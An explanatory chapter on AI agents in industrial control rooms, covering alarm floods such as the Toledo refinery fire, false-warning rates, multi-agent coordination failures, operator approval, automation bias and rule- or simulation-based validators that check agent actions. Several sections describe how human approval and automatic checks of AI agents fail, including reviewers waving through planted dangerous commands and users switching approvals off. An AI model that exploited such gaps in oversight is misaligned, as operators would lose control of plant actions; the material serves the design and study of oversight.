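When the agent resumes control of the valve, the crew also has to explicitly reassign responsibility. They have to decide whether the agent or a person will now monitor the old pump, which is still broken, and record the decision in the log before the next shift arrives.

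## Alarms, messages and the limits of attention

When the reactor agent requests a handover, the operator may already be answering alarms, watching two distillation columns and talking on the radio. Whether the operator reads the request in time depends partly on how many other messages have arrived in the last few minutes.

*Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* defines workload as the share of a person's mental capacity that their tasks take up. *Human Mental Workload*, a survey, collects dozens of competing definitions, but this one is enough for a control room. The first paper also describes performance as an inverted U that peaks at moderate workload. People make more errors when the work exceeds their capacity, and also when they have so little to do that they get bored and stop paying attention.

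An agent can push an operator's workload to both extremes in one night. For five hours it trims the cooling valve and leaves the operator little to do. Then the pump fails, and the operator has to deal with the alarms, the agent's messages and the phone all at once. The average workload for the shift would still look healthy, because the quiet hours offset the overload.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

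An alarm alerts the operator to a problem that needs action. Most of the guidance on how many alarms a person can handle comes from two documents. One is ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. The other is *Alarm Systems* (2024, fourth edition), usually called EEMUA 191 after its publisher, an association of companies that own and run industrial plants.

| Situation | Guidance for one operator |
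|---|---|
| Steady running, long-term average | Fewer than 1 alarm in 10 minutes (EEMUA 191) |
| Most that is manageable in the long term | 12 an hour, or 2 in 10 minutes (both) |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 (EEMUA 191) |
| Share of time in flood | Less than about 1%, over at least 30 days (ISA-18.2) |

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) combines the two documents into a working definition: a flood starts when the rate exceeds ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when it drops below five in ten minutes. The steady-running and post-upset figures come from a paper by the supplier ABB.

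These targets are rules of thumb. According to Chemical Engineering, they are based largely on the practical experience of the companies whose staff sat on the committees. Every alarm also counts the same toward them, although one may need a single click and another a ten-minute conversation with a mechanic.

### The flood at the Toledo refinery

On September 20, 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two employees. In *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), the US Chemical Safety Board counted 3,712 alarms at one control room console in the 12 hours before the fire, or about one every 12 seconds. One operator normally ran that console.

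That morning, a leak and an emergency shutdown in one unit led to problems in others. In the evening, a drum on the crude oil unit began to overfill with naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to gasoline. At 5:41 p.m. a board operator opened a valve that sent naphtha to the coker gas plant. It overfilled a tower and flowed into the fuel gas mix drum, which should hold only gas for the refinery's furnaces and boilers. Two employees drained the drum onto the ground, and the vapor ignited at 6:46 p.m.

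The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m. A board operator radioed the outside crew at 6:17, just after a second, more urgent level alarm. In those seven minutes the console received 55 alarms. The first level alarm was correctly color-coded as high priority, but color-coding doesn't help much when a new alarm arrives about every eight seconds.

The alarms also contained a clue to the cause. The most frequent one in the last 75 minutes reported high flow to the drum from the coker gas plant, the source of the liquid. It sounded 22 times in one minute. CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it, and the naphtha valve stayed open until 7:04 p.m., after the fire had started.

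The alarm flood was only one of the causes. The refinery had not installed effective protection against overfilling, even after the same drum overfilled in 2019. CSB concluded that the flood contributed by overwhelming and distracting the operators, which seems fair given that they faced 55 alarms in seven minutes.

Removing repeated alarms would have helped, but not enough. In those 75 minutes, 203 different alarm points produced 765 alarms, an average of 102 every ten minutes. If software had shown each point only once, the operators would still have received about 27 every ten minutes, well over twice the flood threshold. Getting below the threshold would have required recognizing that many of the points had a common cause.

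Filtering alarms is a reasonable job for an AI agent, though not yet a proven one. Bye (2026), writing from the Halden nuclear research programme in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, treats it as a possible application of language models, but leaves open how correct they would have to be and whether operators would trust them. An agent that hides alarms to reduce workload could also hide an important one. During the Toledo upset, a board operator used a normal technique called shelving to temporarily silence two high-level alarms on the tower that was filling with naphtha.

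The accident also exposed a gap in ISA-18.2. One percent of a month is 7.2 hours, so a plant could have a seven-hour flood on one shift and still meet the monthly target. CSB asked ISA to add targets for individual floods, including their peak rate. ISA said in May 2025 that it intended to do so, according to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025).

### Do an agent's messages count?

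Under the existing definitions, most of an agent's messages aren't alarms. exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm* describes three other categories from the ISA work. An alert reports an abnormal condition that needs assessment or action but doesn't meet the criteria for an alarm. A prompt asks for a timely response in normal operation, such as granting an authorization. A notice needs no timely response. ISA later published a technical report on all three, *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023). According to another ISA report, predictions from a process model are often alerts, if they reach the operator at all, partly because they aren't immediately urgent.

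The distinction between alarms and messages helps designers decide how a message should look and sound. But a plant that counts only alarms could meet its targets even if an agent interrupts the operator with messages every five minutes.

Time is a better measure than the number of messages. If $n_i$ messages of type $i$ arrive in ten minutes and each takes $t_i$ minutes to deal with, they take up this share of the operator's time:

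$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i n_i t_i}{10}$$

Suppose an operator needs one minute to handle an alarm. Ten alarms in ten minutes, the usual threshold for an alarm flood, then take up all of the operator's time. Now suppose that in ten minutes the operator gets two alarms and two messages from the agent, each with a diagnosis that takes three minutes to read and check against the pump's pressure gauge. Handling them takes $2 \times 1 + 2 \times 3 = 8$ minutes, or 80% of the operator's time, even though an alarm report would show a rate well below the flood threshold.

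An agent's messages, including requests for approval, should count against the same budget as alarms whenever they interrupt the operator or need an answer. Log entries that the operator can read when convenient need not count. If one message actually replaces six alarms, the total will fall, so the agent's benefit will show up in the count.

The budget also gives engineers a reason to stop an agent from reporting every tentative conclusion. In the simulated plant in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026), a language model commonly reported intermediate diagnoses before it reached the correct one. An operator who received all of them would spend several minutes of an upset checking wrong diagnoses. The agent could log early diagnoses and interrupt the operator only when a diagnosis has stayed the same for a minute or two,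 or when there is too little time to wait.

### Why most warnings of rare events are false

Because trouble is rare, most of the warnings from an agent that predicts it can also be false, even if the agent is fairly accurate. Suppose the reactor agent checks the process every ten minutes, or about 1,000 times a week, and one of those periods contains a real precursor, an early sign of an upset. If the agent detects 95% of precursors and gives a false warning in 5% of ordinary periods, it would give about 50 false warnings that week and at most one correct one.

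The 999 ordinary periods produce $999 \times 0.05 \approx 50$ false warnings a week, about seven a day. The chance that a given warning is real is

$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{warning}) = \frac{0.95 \times 1}{0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 999} \approx 0.019$$

or about 2%. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made the same argument about cars. Even a sensitive detector with few false alarms will mostly be wrong when it warns of a crash, because crashes are so rare.

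A warning that is right 2% of the time is still useful. The chance of a precursor in any period is 0.1% without the warning, and the warning raises it nineteenfold. At the costs used earlier (\$200 for a check and \$50,000 for an uncaught error), the operator should in theory check every such warning.

Operators may stop checking, just as they may stop answering false handover requests. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites research on the cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alarms lowered trust, slowed responses and made people less likely to respond at all. The size of this effect is uncertain, because *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* points to driving simulator studies in which people complied about equally often despite different false alarm rates. Neither set of findings shows how operators at a particular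 refinery would react in the sixth month of use.

**Threshold.** Engineers can set the agent to warn only on stronger evidence, which reduces false warnings but makes it miss more precursors. The table assumes that the agent gives each period a risk score, and that scores for ordinary and precursor periods follow two bell curves of equal width. The last column shows the losses avoided minus the cost of the checks, assuming that operators check every warning and that checking a real warning always prevents the loss.

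| False warnings, share of ordinary periods | Precursors detected | False warnings a week | Chance a warning is real | Weekly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 50 | 2% | \$37,300 |
| 1% | 83% | 10 | 8% | \$39,500 |
| 0.5% | 76% | 5 | 13% | \$37,000 |
| 0.1% | 58% | 1 | 37% | \$28,600 |

The benefit hardly differs among the first three settings, but the number of interruptions falls tenfold. If the many false warnings at the 5% setting led operators to check only half the warnings, the benefit there would drop to about \$18,700, less than at the strictest setting. Engineers who choose a threshold from detection rates alone will tend to set it too low.

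Grouping warnings can reduce the number of false messages without changing how many precursors the agent detects. False warnings often come in runs because their cause lasts for a while, as with warm cooling water on a hot afternoon. If the 50 false warnings come in ten runs of five and the agent sends one message per run, the operator gets ten false messages a week, and the chance that a message is real rises to about 9%.

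If the false warnings are scattered at random, grouping them does not help, but the agent could wait for two suspicious periods in a row before warning, which works well. Two false ones would occur in a row only about 2.5 times a week, and the agent would still catch about 90% of precursors if they also last for two periods. About one warning in four would then be real. However, waiting would delay each warning by ten minutes, which may be all the lead time available.

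Earlier warnings are wrong more often, as with the handover triggers. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, gives one reason for this in collision warnings: the danger has more time to go away by itself. Suppose that for every real pump failure at the reactor, there are five brief dips in water pressure that look the same 30 minutes before trouble would start, and that four of them recover within the next 20 minutes. A warning 30 minutes before would be right one time in six, and a warning 10 minutes before would be right one time in two.

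A much larger share of the same agent's warnings are also real when trouble is more common. If a precursor occurs in one period out of 20 during a start-up, half of the agent's warnings will be real even at the 5% setting. Trouble does seem to be that much more common during start-ups. At Toledo, the console was in flood for 0.18% of ten-minute periods in January 2022 and 13% in July, when the refinery was starting up. A plant could set a low threshold for start-ups and changes of feed, and a high one for quiet nights.

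### What Honeywell's assistant has shown

Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant is the best-known alarm-predicting product. It predicts alarms an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead, which would have been enough time for the reactor crew that was 80 seconds too slow.

The most detailed accounts come from TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Dips in steam pressure there can trip a compressor and shut down the coker, a unit that cracks heavy oil. With enough warning, operators can cut steam to less important equipment first. Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) reports that the assistant warned of five pressure dips an average of 12 minutes ahead. Its later article, *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026), puts the warning time at 10 to 18 minutes and adds that operators had acted on at least two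 of the alerts.

Neither account gives the false-warning rate, the total number of warnings or the number of dips the assistant missed, nor does the Automation World article on the product's release. Five correct predictions in a working refinery are a real achievement, but the assistant could also have given anywhere from five to five hundred false warnings.

The accuracy figures don't supply the missing information. Thomas Klein, a process control engineer at the refinery, said that accuracy for the steam model "increased by 85%", which could mean that it rose to 85% or nearly doubled from some lower figure. Either way, accuracy is a poor measure of how well software predicts rare events. In the example of 1,000 periods, software that never gave a warning would be 99.9% accurate.

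TotalEnergies also reported about 75% accuracy for two other models. One predicted when the coke drums would need switching, but the refinery dropped it because switching depended on conditions outside the model. The other predicted, on a timescale of weeks, when heater tubes would need cleaning, so a false warning takes up some of a planner's time but doesn't interrupt anyone in an emergency.

The refinery's engineers would like 15 to 25 minutes' warning of steam dips. That would help the operators, but it will probably mean more false warnings unless the model gets better information, such as the weather data the engineers suggest. Honeywell and TotalEnergies could show how reliable the warnings are by publishing how many the model gave during the year-long steam trial, how many were followed by dips, and how many dips came without a warning.

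Another, less demanding part of the pilot attaches guidance to more than 300 existing alarm points. The guidance draws on past events and has been approved by the refinery's experts. It appears only with alarms that would have sounded anyway, so it gives operators more to read but doesn't interrupt them more often. Klein considered it most valuable for new operators. It is still under evaluation.

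Other suppliers publish no more than Honeywell does. ControlRooms, a Texas company, sells a system of four agents that detect anomalies, give advice, record observations and draft shift handovers. In its September release, *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* (Chemical Online), the company reports use at more than 30 plants and promises to cut through false positives, but gives no figure for them.

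### Several agents in one room

A plant that uses several agents has to manage the messages between them as well as those to the operator. *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) examines a shared "workroom" for a nuclear power plant, where several language-model agents and the operators exchange messages. Separate agents track alarms, retrieve procedures, summarize the operators' discussions, and challenge weak claims. A coordinator agent combines their work into one picture. The agents can read plant data but can't operate anything.

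Hildebrandt mainly argues that agents in free conversation won't coordinate themselves. People in a meeting can see who is about to speak and notice when someone has left, but a language-model agent works from a snapshot of the conversation and the plant. It receives no new information while it writes its answer unless other software interrupts it.

The reactor provides an example of each of the main failures.

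| Failure | On the reactor | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stale context | An agent reads at 02:14 that the spare pump is free. A mechanic starts work on it at 02:15. The agent recommends starting it at 02:16. | Timestamps on every reading, and a check for newer data before the message goes out |
| Echo loop | The alarm agent comments on the pump, the procedure agent comments on the comment, and so on. | Messages addressed to one agent, limits on turns, and a pause button |
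| False consensus | Three agents blame the pump because each adopted the first one's wording. | A reviewer agent, and a table linking each claim to its evidence |
| Silence taken for coverage | Nobody mentions water flow. The operator assumes that an agent is watching it, but that agent crashed an hour ago. | An explicit "pass" from each agent with nothing to add, and a visible status for each |

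Echo loops can overwhelm an operator quickly. A typical workroom in the paper has seven agents. If all seven answer an operator's question, and each then answers every message from the other six, the first round produces 7 messages, the second 42 and the third 252. The second round alone would count as a flood if the messages were alarms. An operator who addresses the question to the procedure agent gets one answer.

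False consensus is harder to detect because agreement is normally evidence that a conclusion is right. If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in only one case in 1,000. But if they all rely on the same six-day-old maintenance record, they will all be wrong whenever the record is, and three agents are no better than one. A reviewer agent may not help either if it runs on the same model and reads the same record. Having one agent check a different source, such as the pump's own pressure sensor, would be more useful.

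One remedy is the "pass", which distinguishes an agent that looked and found nothing from one that never received the question. Hildebrandt wants the software to log passes, but not necessarily to trigger replies to them. The operator's screen should probably show passes only as a status light, since seven "nothing to report" messages every ten minutes would take up the attention they are meant to save.

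An operator who returns from a break also needs to catch up without reading the whole conversation. A summary written as a smooth narrative may leave out an objection that later turns out to be right. Hildebrandt proposes structured summaries that separate decisions, open questions, disagreements and out-of-date information, and that distinguish observations from interpretations. An operator could then ask what has changed since 02:00 and what the agents disagree about.

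All of this takes effort, and Hildebrandt accepts that a single agent with good tools is usually easier to test and supervise when the job is simple. More monitors can also produce more false warnings. If seven agents each watched the reactor with the 5% false-warning rate from the earlier example, and their errors were independent, at least one would give a false warning in about 30% of ordinary periods. A plant should therefore have a specific reason for each extra agent, such as a separate stream of information that one agent can't follow.

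The paper is a design analysis based on research on conversation, teamwork and automation, and contains no data from crews. No trial of such a workroom with operators appears to have been published since. The draft programme for the Halden project's October meeting, IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2026* (2025), lists simulator studies of alarm sounds, overview displays and computer-based procedures, but none of a room shared with several agents, though a draft from 2025 can't rule one out. In the online notes *Multi agent patterns*, Hildebrandt calls the shared room the least developed pattern in the current literature.

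Hildebrandt proposes tests, including simulated alarm floods, delayed data and agents that time out. In the most practical one, a trained operator enters an active workroom after an absence and has to identify the state of the plant, the unresolved issues and the decisions waiting for a person. If the operator can't do that quickly, the workroom has failed, however good the individual messages are. A test team could run it with no agents, one agent and seven agents, and time how long each crew takes to find a failing pump.

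## Operator approval and automatic checks of an agent's actions

The usual proposal for keeping an agent safe is to have an operator approve its actions before it carries them out. Each request takes time away from alarms and other work, and people often approve requests they should refuse. In recent research on chemical processes, software also tests each proposed action before it can affect the plant.

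### Approval, veto and limits

An operator can control an agent's actions, such as a 10% cut to a reactor's feed, by approving each one, supervising with a veto, or relying on limits set in advance.

| Arrangement | What the operator does | If the operator is busy |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Judges the cut and consents to it | The agent waits |
| Veto | Can stop the cut within a set time | The agent makes the cut |
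| Limits in advance | Nothing at the time | The agent makes the cut if it is within the limits |

Requiring an operator's approval works for actions that can safely wait. If a wrong action would do little harm, the agent can instead go ahead unless the operator vetoes it, but the operator needs enough time to decide. For example, an operator who needs three minutes to judge a feed cut can't make proper use of a veto that expires after one. Engineers and operators can also set limits on what the agent may do in advance, when they have more time to think, but they have to foresee the situations in which the agent will act.

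A single approval can also cover a whole plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect users' preferences more than concerns about danger, but they suggest that people read plans. For the reactor, the agent could present the changeover to the spare pump as one plan, so the operator can see why each valve has to open before the next step.

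### Does approval make an agent safe?

The argument that it does needs five premises:

1. The operator notices the request.
2. The operator has the evidence and competence to judge it.
3. The operator has time to judge it.
4. The operator is free to refuse.
5. Refusal leaves the plant safe.

The alarm flood at Toledo is a warning about the first, because a request for approval would have had to compete with it.

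Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, tested language-model agents on a simulated plant. When a drum that collects liquid from the top of a distillation column began to leak, the agent lowered the drum's level setpoint. The controller reaches a lower level by drawing more liquid out, so the drum emptied faster. The plant shut down about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when no agent intervened. Lowering the setpoint looks sensible when the level is already falling, so an operator would have had to know how the level loop works to see the mistake.

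The same plant shuts down in just under seven minutes if the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column fails. In a separate test, the monitoring software took two minutes to confirm this fault, which would leave less than five. A three-minute check fits into that time unless another three-minute request is ahead of it.

Operators who are formally free to refuse an agent's action may still be under pressure to approve it. When the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in the North Sea in 1988, the neighboring Claymore platform kept pumping oil into their shared pipeline because its manager was reluctant to stop production without agreement from the company onshore. A control-room operator who has to justify every refusal but no approvals is under a milder form of the same pressure. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that the person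 overseeing an agent should not benefit from approving its output. That is hard to arrange in a plant, where the operator is usually responsible for production too, but managers can at least stop counting refusals against operators.

Refusing an agent's proposal is often a poor choice too. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios that Vyas and Mercangöz tested ended in a plant stop, so an operator who refused every proposal would have had the same 18 stops. During the drum leak, however, refusal would have given the operator 23 more minutes. An approval request should therefore show what will probably happen if the operator refuses, and offer a fallback alongside refusal.

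Even if all five premises hold for each request, a series of individually reasonable actions can have a bad result. In another scenario, a faulty valve restricted gas flow out of the reactor, and an agent repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure setpoint. After the fault had cleared, the plant stopped because a drum elsewhere had run low. An operator who judged the agent's changes one at a time could easily have approved them all.

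### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favor an automated suggestion over other evidence. It leads to commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the automation did not flag it. Complacency is one cause of omission errors.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and two colleagues tested professional airline pilots in a simulator. The test included a false warning of an engine fire, with an instruction to shut the engine down. Every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would not shut down an engine in response to such an alert but would reduce its power to idle.

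In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simple simulated mission while watching gauges. Some students also had a computer that was usually right about when to respond. When the computer failed to mention an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted it.

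Expertise doesn't seem to remove the problem. Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers a tool that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the tool failed near the end of the simulation, considerably fewer controllers spotted the conflict than when they had worked without it. In later experiments by Skitka's group, holding people accountable for accuracy reduced their errors, but adding a second person didn't help them notice what the automation had missed.

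None of these people were plant operators, and the aids were simple by current standards. Still, the distinction between the two errors shows a gap in approval, which can prevent only commission errors. An agent that fails to propose a necessary action sends no request. In four of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios, a single pump failed and its standby was available. The smallest model they tested, run without a validator, proposed nothing in any of the four, so an operator would have had no request to review.

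### How people review the work of coding agents

Most field evidence from 2025 and 2026 on approving agents' actions concerns software developers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests, and a later article from the company put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate alone proves little, because most requests are harmless.

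Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, a model that sorts commands into allowed and blocked, stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make that classifier the default. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, but the artificial setting alone does not easily explain the decline within sessions.

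Approval rates can also rise over longer periods, as reviewers gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes that agents had submitted. In the tenth of reviews done with the most experience, the approval rate was 14.5 percentage points higher than in the tenth done with the least, and reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Habituation is a plausible explanation, because approval of changes written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, and the typical agent change didn't get smaller. But some reviewers may have learned to give agents more suitable tasks, in which case more approval would be appropriate.

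Other people stop reviewing altogether. The Decoder reported, based on Anthropic's usage data, that new users let the coding agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may be replacing approval with supervision, which is reasonable if they are watching the agent and can undo any damage.

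Approval requests also need to tell the operator what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. In a plant, "Set FV-204 to 38%" would be similarly uninformative, whereas an operator could judge "Cut reactor feed by 10%, which gains about 20 minutes of cooling" because it states the effect.

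Nobody appears to have measured any of this with plant crews, so it is unclear how much applies to a control room. A developer may face hundreds of requests in a session and can usually restore an old version of a file. Plant operators are trained on their unit, get fewer requests and know that a mistake could hurt a colleague, so they may well catch far more than 13.6%. But they also have to answer alarms while they read. At 40 requests a shift, they would pass 50 during their second shift, although sleep between shifts may restore some of their attention.

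A plant could measure how often operators catch bad requests by planting errors, one of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues list. The agent's software would occasionally send a deliberately bad request, which the control system would reject even if the operator approved it. One test a week gives about 50 a year, enough to estimate a 60% catch rate to within roughly 14 percentage points. Operators should know about the tests. Otherwise, they will lose a good deal of trust in the agent and the managers when they first discover one.

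### Software that checks the proposal

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent has no authority to carry out its own proposals. Monitoring software detects a fault, and other software retrieves the relevant facts about the plant. The language model then proposes a recovery, which a validator accepts or rejects before the plant receives any command. If the validator rejects the proposal, the model receives the reason and tries again. If the model uses up its attempts, an engineered fallback takes over.

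A rule-based validator checks whether the equipment exists, whether the plant's current mode permits the action, and whether the commands are compatible. These checks are fast, but they can't predict how the process will respond, so the validator might accept a 75°C setpoint that the reactor's weak cooling pump could never reach. A simulation-based validator copies the plant's current state into a model, applies the proposed action and runs the model forward. It would catch the unreachable setpoint, but it takes longer and depends on the model's accuracy.

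Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested this arrangement on simulations of a laboratory unit that mixes liquids from several tanks and a stirred-tank reactor with three PID loops, much like the example reactor used here. They ran every fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models.

| Process and faults | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit, five faults | 50 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
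| Reactor, fouled heat transfer | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor, weak outlet pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor, cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Average run times were 33 to 52 seconds. On the reactor, a run counted as a success only if the validator accepted a proposal within the retry limit. With the cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1-mini usually needed about two retries, while GPT-4o-mini succeeded only when the validator accepted its first proposal. Validator feedback can correct a slip but doesn't help much if the model has misunderstood the problem.

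The researchers gave the agent the correct diagnosis, and diagnosis is often the hardest part of handling an upset. Also, the simulation could test proposals only against faults that someone had already modeled.

### How the validators compared

OperAItor is a harder test. Its simulated plant makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms, five pairs of pumps and 11 safety functions that the agent can't override. The agent can change setpoints and the feed rate, start standby pumps and operate some auxiliary equipment. It also has to work from an imperfect diagnosis. One diagnostic method ranked a real fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios.

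Vyas and Mercangöz compared an agent without a validator to agents that each used one of four validators. The first, a "judge", was a second call to the same language model. The second was a digital twin that simulated the next 30 minutes and searched for an action that did better than doing nothing. The third was rule-based and required a complete record, evidence from trusted plant data, a named hazard, and compliance with authority and procedures. The fourth added a 30-minute simulation to those rules.

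The simulation in that last validator uses a safety margin. For an upper limit $L$, a normal value $s_{\text{nom}}$ and a predicted value $s$, the margin is

$$m = \frac{L - s}{L - s_{\text{nom}}}$$

The margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. The validator rejects an action if it crosses a limit, or if its lowest predicted margin is more than 0.2 below the lowest margin with no action. The reactor has a target of 80°C and a limit of 95°C. Suppose the tank would peak at 89°C with no action and at 93.5°C with the proposed one. The lowest margins are $6/15 = 0.4$ and $1.5/15 = 0.1$, a difference of 0.3, so the validator rejects the action even though it would never trigger a shutdown.

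Here are the plant stops in 20 scenarios, compared with 18 when no agent intervened:

| Model | No validator | Judge | Digital twin | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding only on new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, on new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, on new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
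| Llama 3.2 3B, on new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Most of the improvement came from adding an agent, with or without validators. Validators made a clear difference in two cases: when GPT-5 nano could intervene every five minutes, and when the model was the weakest of the four. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little. Besides blocking bad commands, the rules may have helped Llama by making it fill in a structured record, which could have guided it toward a usable command.

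The judge did worst in the cases that most needed a check. A model that reviews its own proposal is likely to repeat its mistake. The rule-based validator has some protection against this because it doesn't accept the agent's diagnosis as evidence. Similarly, Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. An operator who reads a fluent request has no such protection, which is a good reason to put the sensor readings above the agent's reasoning on the screen.

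Speed could change the ranking in a real plant, because Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the agent and validator worked. With GPT-5 nano deciding on new events, a decision took 8 seconds on average without a validator, 28 with the rules and 118 with the digital twin. With Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B running on local hardware, the digital twin raised the average to 336 and 405 seconds respectively, longer than the roughly five minutes that remain after the monitoring software confirms that the column's return pump has failed. The digital twin was also an exact copy of the simulated plant, which no digital twin of a real plant will be. Stronger models than these four now exist and might propose better actions, but they wouldn't correct errors in the digital twin.

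### What approval adds to a validator

Suppose the reactor agent makes 40 requests a shift and the operator spends three minutes on each, for a total of two hours. If 1% are bad, that is 0.4 a shift, and an operator who catches 60% of them lets 0.16 through. Now add a validator that catches 90%. With $N$ requests, a bad share $b$, a validator catch rate $v$ and an operator who catches a share $h_m$ of what the validator misses, the number of bad actions that pass is

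$$N\,b\,(1-v)(1-h_m)$$

| Checks | Bad actions per shift | Per year, at two shifts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 0.16 | 117 |
| Validator only | 0.04 | 29 |
| Both, if their misses are independent | 0.016 | 12 |
| Both, if the operator misses everything the validator misses | 0.04 | 29 |

In the last case, the operator spends two hours a shift and prevents nothing. This could happen if the operator and the validator rely on the same drifting thermometer.

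In Anthropic's experiment, people and the classifier tended to miss the same dangerous commands. The classifier missed 116 of 1,053, and people refused only six of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier caught. If the operator's catch rate fell in the same proportion, from 60% overall to about 23% on the validator's misses, about 0.031 bad actions would pass each shift, which is much closer to the pessimistic figure than to the optimistic one. This estimate is only a rough guide because the experiment involved software and people who missed most of the dangerous commands.

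The validator also makes the operator's checks less productive. It raises the checking time for each bad action the operator catches from 8 hours to 83, even if misses are independent, and few people would stay alert for that long between catches. The operator would do better to look at evidence the validator doesn't have, such as a second thermometer or a report from a colleague at the pump.

Retries give a bad proposal more chances to pass the validator. In OperAItor, the agent could make up to four proposals for each decision. If every proposal were bad and the validator had an independent 10% chance of missing each one, one would pass in $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%, of cases. The true figure is probably lower, because feedback should improve later proposals and a validator that rejects the first will often reject a similar one. But after three rejections in a row, an agent probably needs a person's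 attention, and Anthropic's coding agent goes back to asking its user at that point.

### What remains for the operator to judge

The agent and the validator lack the same local facts. For example, a simulation can show that starting the spare pump would restore cooling, but the operator still has to check that no mechanic is working on the pump.

Operators also have to judge whether the validator's simulation matches the actual plant. If pressure and temperature readings disagree in a way they never have before, the simulation may be missing the real fault. Its approval is then weak evidence that the agent's action is safe, and a call to the outside crew would be more informative.

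Someone also has to decide when to stop trying corrective actions and shut the plant down in a controlled way. Four of the OperAItor scenarios involved a loss of cooling at the top of the column, and Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that kept the plant within its safety limits, although a combination might have worked. In such cases, an agent that keeps proposing actions could delay the decision to shut down.

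Finally, approving a command doesn't ensure that it works. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineering design case in which the software saves a drawing but the dimension the agent meant to change stays the same. Similarly, if the reactor's water flow hasn't risen after a pump command, the operator has to find out why.

### When an agent should ask

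*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares an agent that asks its reviewer to approve five actions a day with one that asks for 500 approvals. The second agent may not be safer even though it asks more often, because a tired reviewer may approve the one dangerous action among hundreds of harmless ones. A plant therefore needs a rule for which requests an operator should review.

The earlier comparison between the cost of a check and the cost of an error provides one. If $p$ is the chance that the action is bad after any automatic check, $h$ the share of bad actions that the operator catches, $L$ the loss from a bad action and $c$ the cost of a check, the agent should ask when

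$$p\,h\,L > c \quad\text{or}\quad L > \frac{c}{p\,h}$$

If an operator's check costs \$200 and catches 60% of bad actions, and 1% of the agent's actions are bad, the agent should ask for approval when a mistake could cost more than about \$33,000. If a validator has already cut the share of bad actions to 0.1%, the threshold rises to about \$333,000. It would rise further if the operator caught a smaller share of the bad actions that the validator missed.

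Reversibility lowers the loss $L$, which should include only what remains after someone notices the mistake and undoes the action. A wrong feed cut might cost \$50,000 if it lasted all night but only \$1,000 if the operator restored the feed after ten minutes. The \$1,000 figure applies only if someone would notice the mistake, so the agent still has to report the cut.

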